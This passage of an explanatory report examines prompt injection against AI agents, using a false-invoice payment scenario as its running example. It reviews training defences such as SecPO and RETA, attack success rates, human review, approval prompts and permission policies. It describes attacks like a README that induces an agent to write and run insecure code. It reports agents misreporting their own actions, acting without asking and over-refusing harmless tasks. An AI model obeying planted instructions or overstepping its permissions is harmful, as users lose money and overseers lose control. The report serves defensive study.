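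The theorem about identical situations also leaves out how often the emails are false. The two error rates add up to 1 whether one change-of-bank email in ten is false or one in a million. If holding back a genuine payment costs $50 and paying a thief costs $10,000, paying automatically is cheaper only when fewer than about one in 200 of these emails is false. Above that rate, the agent should hold every payment, and its unavoidable errors then cost $50 each.

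A rule about actions can also be exact, unlike a rule about meaning. Amer and colleagues prove that software can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. For example, it can enforce "never pay an account that isn't on this list" whatever the email says, though someone still has to put the right accounts on the list. It can't enforce "never pay a thief" this way because it can't detect who is a thief.

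## Can a model be trained to ignore planted instructions?

Training changes what the model does after reading an email, whereas a filter checks the email beforehand. A planted command can therefore reach a trained model and have no effect. Developers have made large gains this way since 2024, and on some tests the best commercial models now follow planted instructions in well under 1% of attempts. Attackers who can adapt or retry still succeed more often. Training helps much less with the false account number, which contains no instruction to ignore.

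### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024 OpenAI began training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's system message ranks highest, the user's request next, and tool output lowest. An email that an agent fetches is tool output, so if it contains an order to transfer money, the model should ignore the order and carry on with the user's request.

OpenAI later strengthened this ranking in GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning, rewarding responses that followed it. OpenAI reports that the model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on a test of conflicts between the system message and the user. Its score on conflicts between the system message and the developer stayed at 0.86. The model became no more likely to refuse legitimate requests on one test and only slightly more likely on another. But its win rate in chat comparisons with the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

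An instruction hierarchy determines which of two conflicting instructions the agent should follow. "Please use our new account" doesn't conflict with "pay the invoices that are due", so the hierarchy alone doesn't determine whether the agent should use the new account.

### What a training pair contains

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign are related methods for training a model to keep instructions and data apart. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work before proposing a successor. StruQ gives untrusted text its own message type. Well-written software can prevent an email from closing that message or changing its type, but the email can still contain imitations of the markers that separate messages, so the model has to learn to respect only the real ones.

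Meta SecAlign trains a model to ignore planted instructions using pairs of responses, neither of which has to be written by hand. The developer takes an ordinary exercise, made up of a request and some data, and plants an unrelated request at the beginning or end of the data. For example, the original request might be for the total on an invoice, and the planted one for a list of French rivers. The preferred response is the total, which the developer gets by giving the original model the invoice without the planted text. The rejected response is the list of rivers.

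The training method is called direct preference optimisation. Write $x_{\text{inj}}$ for the input with the planted text. For any input $x$, let $R(x)$ be the odds that the model in training gives the preferred response, meaning the probability of that response divided by the probability of the rejected one. Let $R_0(x)$ be the same odds for the original model. Training adjusts the model to reduce

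$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{R(x_{\text{inj}})}{R_0(x_{\text{inj}})}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the original. The quantity shrinks as the model favours the preferred response more strongly than the original model did.

Meta SecAlign resisted most fixed attacks but, like StruQ, failed against the adaptive attacks of 2025. Chen and colleagues attribute this failure to the standard of comparison used in training and the weakness of the practice attacks.

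### SecPO

The original model is easy to hijack, so a model in training can improve on it and still obey many planted commands. SecPO instead compares the model in training with how the original behaves when nothing has been planted, by replacing $x_{\text{inj}}$ with the clean input $x_{\text{clean}}$ in the formula's denominator.

Suppose the two responses are the only possible ones. The original model lists the rivers 80% of the time with the planted text and 0.1% of the time with the clean invoice. Partway through training, the new model lists them 50% of the time with the planted text. Its odds of giving the right answer are 1 to 1, which is four times better than the original's odds on the same input (1 to 4) but far worse than the original's odds on the clean invoice (999 to 1). With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used, SecPO pushes the model about 1.4 times as hard on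 this example as the other formula does. Both formulas push in the same direction, but SecPO gives more weight to examples in which the planted text swayed the original model most.

To make the practice attacks harder, the researchers had one language model propose eight versions of the planted text for each example. The model in training responded to all eight, and a third model scored how well each had worked. This cycle ran 30 times, producing 240 attempts per example. In one finished example, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the planted text presents an unrelated word puzzle as a required validation step. Training a small Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. The researchers then reused the finished examples to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

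The table shows the results for the larger model. DTaP is a set of 1,838 fixed attacks on agents doing many kinds of work. All the AgentDojo tests also used a prompt that repeats the user's request.

| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | No defence | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack success | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, success within 800 adaptive tries | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
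| DTaP, fixed attack success | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDyn, utility | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| AgentDojo, utility | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded against SecPO in seven of 80 cases. A rate based on so few cases is imprecise, but the drop from 78.8% is too large to be due to chance. The harder practice attacks and the new formula both contributed. On the separation test by Zverev and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 93.7% of cases. Harder practice attacks reduced that to 60.9%, and adding the new formula reduced it to 13.3%.

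The training used only text, but it also helped against commands written on images. Attackers who had up to 1,600 tries with such images never succeeded against SecPO, but they succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on their goal.

Many of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one, a user asked the agent to repair a software environment, and the project's README claimed that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran insecure code. The agent wrote and ran it. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

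SecPO raised the median cost of finding a successful attack fivefold, from $2.56 to $13.20. That would hardly deter a thief who hopes to collect $50,000 on a false invoice.

### RETA

An attacker can reword planted text endlessly but can't change what the user asked for. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to check each action against the user's request. Their method, RETA, trains the model to write out its reasoning before it calls a tool. In that reasoning, the model should identify anything in the latest tool output that tries to redirect it, and show that the planned call follows from the user's request alone.

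Training rewards the model for not carrying out the attacker's task, for completing the user's task, and for reasoning that passes both checks. The first two rewards carry more weight than the third.

The practice attacks come from another model, which also learns by reinforcement. In a pilot experiment, such a model kept reusing two templates that worked. Training a defender on its attacks raised the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. He et al. then gave the attacker an extra reward for new strategies. Their software summarises the strategy behind each attack and keeps a dictionary of the main types. The attacker gets a larger reward when its latest attempt fits these types poorly.

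Six black-box adaptive attacks on RETA had an average success rate of 2.92% on Qwen3-4B (7 of 240 cases) and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B (9 of 240). In a black-box attack, the attacker can observe the agent's behaviour but not the model's internal calculations. Each attack was run on 40 AgentDojo cases per model.

These percentages are lower than SecPO's, but RETA isn't necessarily the better defence, because it was tested against much weaker attackers. They succeeded only 32.1% and 14.2% of the time against undefended models, and 12.5% and 5.00% of the time against Meta SecAlign. The search that Chen and colleagues used beat Meta SecAlign in 78.8% of AgentDojo cases, though on a different model.

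RETA sometimes failed because the model correctly described an instruction as untrusted but still called the tool that carried it out. At other times, the model refused to use outside data that the task required. Under adaptive attack, the Qwen model completed the user's task in 55.8% of cases, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign. Refusing outside data would be a serious problem for the office assistant, because it can't work out a supplier's account number from the user's request alone.

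### Results for commercial models

OpenAI does something similar on a larger scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company uses an automated attacker of that name, which learns through self-play, to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 and since followed by GPT-6.2, against such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect attacks on the model succeeded 0.21% of the time in internal tests, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both the training and the tests used GPT-Red's approach, so an unfamiliar attacker may succeed more often.

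Failure rates also vary greatly between tests. OpenAI built a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information, and repeatedly revised it to make it more tempting. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra read and used the board in some runs but never followed the instructions.

The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, against 1,810 attacks collected earlier in 2026. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's system card reports a 2.0% attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The card also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 results may come from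 different versions of Gray Swan's test, so they are only roughly comparable.

Trajectory Labs compared the companies' models directly in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned and published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had no access to them beforehand. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a data leak or financial fraud.

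| Models | Attack success without added safeguards | Attack success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 attempts against each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The first column is the better guide to what training achieved, because the agents in the second column had additional defences. Claude Code scanned tool results for planted instructions and used a classifier to check whether each action matched the user's wishes, while OpenAI's Codex used its own automatic reviewer. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test didn't include the companies' own browser protections. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

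Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. The evaluation therefore measures how well attacks on one model transfer to others, not how each model would do against attacks adapted to it. Meta SecAlign's results on AgentDojo show how large that difference can be. It's also unclear whether using Opus 4.7 helped or hurt Anthropic, because attacks on an older Claude model might work especially well on its successors, or Anthropic might already have fixed the weaknesses they exploit.

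### What a very low rate means

If the 0.09% average covers Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 equally, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Both could have come from the same scenario on the same model. If so, an attacker who found that scenario would succeed about one time in five, even though the average is below one in a thousand.

The 720 attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, so they weren't independent. Even if they had been, zero successes would rule out only success rates above about 0.4%. If none of the 72 scenarios works, the 3/n rule used earlier for false alarms limits the share of similar scenarios that might work to about 4%.

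Low success rates also add up when agents read a lot. Suppose a company's agents read ten million pages a day, and one page in 100,000 contains an injection, close to the rate Khodayari and colleagues found. The agents would encounter 100 injections a day. A success rate of 0.09% would mean about 33 successful attacks a year, and a rate of 0.21% about 77. The actual damage would probably be smaller, because most injections on the public web are cruder than those in the tests.

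Criminals who choose their targets can improve their chances of success. If each attempt independently has a 0.09% chance of working, an attacker would need about 770 emails for an even chance of at least one success. The emails could go to 770 different companies, so no single company would receive a suspicious number. All customers of a model use the same trained network, so wording that works on one company's agent may work on many others until the developer responds.

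Repeated attacks on the same target usually raise the chance of success more slowly than independent attempts would. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Attacks succeeded about 18% of the time with one attempt and nearly 80% of the time within 200. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach that level. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, but repeated attempts still raised the success rate more than fourfold.

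OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic warns that its added safeguards don't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Useful instructions and false facts

A model can also learn to ignore too much. On AgentDyn, where the agent's next steps should depend on what it reads, Chen and colleagues measured a utility of 70.0% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.5 reached 83.3%, and even the undefended Qwen model, which is far smaller than GPT-5.5, reached 71.7%. Opus 5 had excellent security results, but much of its utility shortfall came from refusing harmless tasks, which attack success rates don't measure.

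SecPO trains a model to disregard planted text. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem to train a model that reliably follows outside instructions only when they are consistent with the user's request. Relevance to the task isn't enough to establish that consistency, since the insecure code in the README looked relevant to the repair. SecPO also assumes that the software has already marked which text the model should trust.

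The false account number is harder still. SecPO trains the model to respond as though the attacker's text weren't there. The developer can supply that response during training because the developer planted the text. In a real invoice with the wrong account number, the correct response would contain the supplier's real number, which the model may have no way of knowing. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to use misleading information more often, such as a false bug report that leads an agent to install the attacker's software. They point out that it's hard even to specify what the model should do in such cases, because the same information can deceive people.

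## Why can't a person read every page the agent reads?

A model can't tell that a supplier's account number is wrong if it has nothing to compare the number with, but the person who usually pays that supplier might notice at once. It therefore seems sensible to have people check what agents do, by reading an agent's inputs, watching it work, or going through its log afterwards. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls the last two "real-time monitoring" and "post-hoc auditing".

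| Kind of checking | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the inputs | An attack that the person recognises before the agent acts on it | An attack in text that the person can't see, has no time to read or has no reason to doubt |
| Watching the agent | The rest of a task that has visibly gone wrong | A harmful step that looks normal or happens too fast to stop |
| Auditing the log | A repeat of the same attack, and lasting damage if someone can still undo the action | The first harmful action |

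### Fourteen hours of reading

Suppose an agent reads 200 web pages of 1,000 words each to answer a question. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading what the agent read would take

$$\frac{200 \times 1{,}000}{238} \approx 840 \text{ minutes},$$

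or 14 hours. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the range is roughly 11 to 19 hours. These are speeds for ordinary reading. Someone hunting for one suspicious sentence would probably go more slowly.

The reading grows in proportion to the number of agents. Ten agents doing similar tasks would produce 140 hours of reading, or three and a half working weeks. If each agent finished its task in an hour, the company would need 14 people per agent, reading without a break, to keep up.

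A person who read all 200 pages could usually have answered the question without the agent, because the reading was most of the job. Similarly, if a small office receives 300 emails a week averaging 150 words each, someone could read them all in a little over three hours, but that person could also pay the invoices while reading. Passi and Singh point out that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about the burden of oversight in general.

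Reading the agent's own messages instead of its sources doesn't always save much time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two cities farthest apart among the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to name those two cities. The messages contained 7,230 words and would take half an hour to read.

### What a 5% sample finds

A reviewer could read a random 10 of the 200 pages, which would take about 40 minutes. If an attacker planted one page, the sample would have a 10/200, or 5%, chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read 190 pages.

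Sampling works better for common faults. If the software garbled the tables on 20 of the 200 pages, the probability that a sample of ten would include at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{180}{10}\Big/\binom{200}{10} \approx 0.66.$$

Sampling can also uncover an attack that keeps coming back. If the same planted page appeared in every task and the reviewer sampled 5% of the pages each time, the reviewer's chance of having sampled it at least once would pass 50% at the fourteenth task, by which time the agent would have read it 14 times.

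These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a planted page when they see it. If they recognise only half of them, the 5% chance falls to 2.5%. A reviewer could improve the odds by reading only the pages that supplied a payee or an account number, if the log records which pages those were.

### What careful reading would still miss

Even a reviewer with unlimited time could miss text that the agent read, because a page can contain text that people can't see, and a server can send the agent a different page from the one it sends a person. The reviewer would need a saved copy of exactly what entered the agent's context window.

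A false statement also looks like a true one. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) planted text on a test website about New York and asked OpenAI's agent Operator to summarise the site. The agent gave false information about the city, and a user who read only the summary would have had to know New York well to notice. The wrong account number is even harder to notice, because few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart, and a reviewer who opens the original invoice will find the same wrong number there.

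The harm may also come long after the assistant reads the page. If it saves a false account number in March and uses it in June, reviewers would see only a routine note in March and a genuine invoice in June.

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

Someone who watches an agent has less to read because they only follow what it does. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how well this works on pages with dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. They built 16 websites in the style of well-known shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and oversaw the agent Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of it, which they could pause. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping counted as an objection. The researchers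 didn't tell them the study was about manipulation.

People overseeing Operator avoided ten of the 16 patterns more often than people working alone, did equally well on four and did worse on two. Tang and colleagues count the ties as improvements, so they report improvements on 14. Only ten to twelve people did each task in each condition, so the two declines could be due to one or two people.

Much of the improvement may have come from the agent. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns without help and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With a person overseeing, the avoidance rate for those 11 was between 90.9% and 100%. The results were weaker for the five patterns where Operator had left the decision to the user:

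| Dark pattern | Avoided, person alone | Avoided, person overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions (confusing wording) | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Bad defaults (pre-selected settings) | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration (an optional account that looks compulsory) | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Overseers still did better than people working alone on four of these five, often by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending tasks this way would also stop some injections, but it means abandoning some legitimate tasks.

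Overseers paid less attention to the rest of the page. When asked, they said they had noticed nothing manipulative 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, often missing actions as they did so. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

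Dark patterns are designed to manipulate people, so these rates don't carry over directly to prompt injection, but the narrowed attention probably does. Someone watching the agent handle a false invoice will see it open the invoice, copy the details and make a payment, as they expected.

### Attention and skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is happening, yet they still have to step in when something unusual happens. For example, an employee who stops handling invoices may forget what each supplier normally charges, and would then be less likely to notice an unusual invoice.

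Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is indirect, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In a more directly relevant experiment from October 2026, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

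Participants fixed 28% of these silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the work is sound. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

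In other tasks, the checks failed visibly, which seems to have sharpened people's attention only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But an office assistant might pay hundreds of invoices correctly before it receives a false one, which gives its overseer far more time to relax.

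More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. The pattern still fits Bainbridge's argument that overseers need the abilities they stop practising when they delegate, but the study was too short to measure any loss of skill.

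Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise. The improvement between the two rounds suggests that people can learn when someone shows them what they missed, although practice alone might also explain the improvement. In ordinary work they may never learn what they missed, because an attacker who steals from them has no reason to tell them.

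### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

An employer can supply that feedback by planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries". An office could add an invoice with a wrong account number to the week's emails, block the payment in advance and see whether the reviewer catches it. If the reviewer misses it, the employer can give them a break, move them to other work for a while or retrain them.

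Measuring a low miss rate takes many planted errors. A reviewer who caught all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14% of similar errors (with 95% confidence). The result also applies only to errors like the ones planted. Someone who always spots a misspelt supplier name may never notice a changed digit, so the planted errors have to be as subtle as a real attacker's.

Monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may try to improve their score instead of their checking. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They base these measures on research on automation and human attention but don't test them on people overseeing agents.

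### Checking the log afterwards

An auditor can stop, go back and look things up, which is hard to do while watching a live agent, but may still miss the mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge completed answers from a web agent, with about five minutes for each. Using the agent's standard log, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. The researchers also built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People using it found errors faster but again caught 13 of 24. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard log.

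In an earlier study by the same team, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. An attacker can exploit this, since an agent that pays a false invoice may have followed a reasonable procedure.

The log also has to record what the agent did, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In one session, the agent logged that it had added three items to an online order. The user believed it, but the browser showed only two. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest checking the agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions. Software could do some of this checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests monitors that look for important choices an agent made without telling the user, and that point to the evidence so the user can check. If such a monitor is a language model, though, text planted in the log might mislead it too.

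Audits can still reveal problems that a check of the final answer would miss. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the average speed of a group of flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

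### What people know that the agent doesn't

The strongest reason to keep people involved is that they know what they want, including things they never thought to tell the agent. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a website secretly added an extra item to the shopping cart. Of the people working alone, 70% noticed and corrected it, and one explained that they had meant to buy one, not two. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use an agent to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Only the user could know whether the family lived in the state and which days they planned to visit, and the answer depended on both. In the invoice task, the user might know that a supplier's owner always phones before changing anything.

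People can use this knowledge without reading everything if they see the few details that matter. A researcher in the biology laboratory checked one of the agent's analyses by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so he could quickly see if something had gone badly wrong. For the office assistant, the equivalent might be a weekly list of suppliers whose account numbers have changed. Checking three changes by phone is much easier than reading 300 emails, but the list would miss new suppliers unless it also included first payments.

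Logs let a company repair damage and learn from it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that nobody can correct an agent's misconduct without a detailed record of it. If the office's log includes the exact text the agent received, the company can find the false email, warn the real supplier, ask the bank to recall the payment, and delete the false account number from the agent's memory. It can also use the email to test future defences. Passi and Singh advise organisations to secure access to such records, and the right to an independent review, before they adopt an agent.

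A company can leave more to audits when it can undo the agent's actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logging and later verification may be enough for low-risk browsing, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. A person who reviews a consequential change only after it has happened is not a meaningful control, according to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026). If a company audits Friday's payments on Monday, it can stop the next transfer to a thief's account but may be unable to recover the first.

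## Do approval prompts catch harmful actions?

With an approval prompt, the user must allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. This leaves much less to check than reviewing everything the agent reads. The office assistant may read 300 emails in a week but make only a dozen payments. Unlike an audit, the prompt comes before the harm, and it works the same way however the attacker's text reached the agent. A planted command to send money to a stranger still has to become a payment request, which the user can refuse.

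Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask for approval far more than a dozen times a week. Their users approve nearly every request, and in the largest experiment most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

### What programmers do when the agent asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, users approved 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%.

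A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful user should approve 97% of all requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts concern safe, routine commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to consider. A rejected plan may only mean that the user preferred another approach, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how many dangerous commands users approved.

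Users' settings are stronger evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. About 62% of users had either used the mode that skips all prompts or set Claude Code to stop prompting for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off.

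After many approval prompts, people pay less attention and eventually approve by habit, which is called approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about it and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which cancelled out the time the agent saved. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they say.

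Some tools use past approvals to predict what a user will allow. Salerno and colleagues warn against reading too much into those approvals, since a user who clicked "allow" forty times may have been tired or late for a deadline.

### One dangerous command among the safe ones

To find out what people miss in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

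Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's "auto mode", which approves or blocks actions without asking the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
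| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and a human reviewer together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though some of the decline may come from differences between people, since those who click through prompts without reading them also reach the fiftieth sooner.

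The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer protecting a company's live database might check more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that a prompt alone doesn't make people check what they're approving, but it's a poor estimate of how often an accounts clerk would approve a theft.

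Anthropic found a smaller difference in real work. It had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work.

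### Prompts that don't show what will happen

Even an attentive reader would fail to spot the harm in some prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of these, someone had suffered confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive or a lost project. The rest were demonstrations of possible attacks or flaws that nobody had yet exploited.

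Zhong and colleagues judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. A few cases involved both problems. People choose what to complain about in public, so these counts don't measure how common each problem is. But they show that the two problems make each other worse, because users who can't tell what a prompt means have little reason to keep reading prompts.

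An uninformative prompt typically shows a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever that file contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that tidies up a project and rebuilds it. Each folder defines tidying up differently, so the command deletes temporary files in one folder and the source code in another. The prompt is identical in both cases, so a reviewer could not tell them apart by reading it more carefully.

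A payment prompt has the same weakness. "Pay Hill Supplies $4,200, account 20481937" describes the action completely, but the user doesn't know who owns the account.

Prompt injection accounted for 21 of the 290 reports. In 130, the model made a mistake, such as deleting files the user had asked it to rename. An approval system therefore has to catch mistakes as well as attacks, and mistakes may be far more common.

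### Rules set in advance

People who tire of prompts could instead decide once what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 attempted actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them. This "overreach" included reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

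One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

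| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked a smaller share of overreach than the group asked to approve every action, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and the model's selection was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

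The rules failed mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", and only 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Most decisions therefore came back as prompts, and participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked both overreach actions without blocking anything useful.

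It's less clear why this group approved so much more when asked. Anyone who chose "never" received no prompts in that category, so the prompts went to the more permissive participants, which could explain part of the difference in approval rates. It can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since that figure includes everything the rules blocked automatically. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't test this. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control doesn't indicate how well a design protects people.

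The group asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of overreach, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but their differences may help explain the gap. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions overreached. A programmer may face hundreds of technical prompts, nearly all for harmless actions. Prompts seem to work tolerably well when they are few, clear and often worth refusing, but daily use of an agent rarely meets all three conditions.

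In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June. They found that the commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could neither inspect nor adjust. Even with the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", Claude once created an email draft without asking, apparently because it inferred permission from the user's request.

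Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. If the owner of the small company allowed payments to a supplier in January and stopped trusting that supplier in June, most of these designs would offer no obvious way to withdraw the permission.

### A classifier in place of the reviewer

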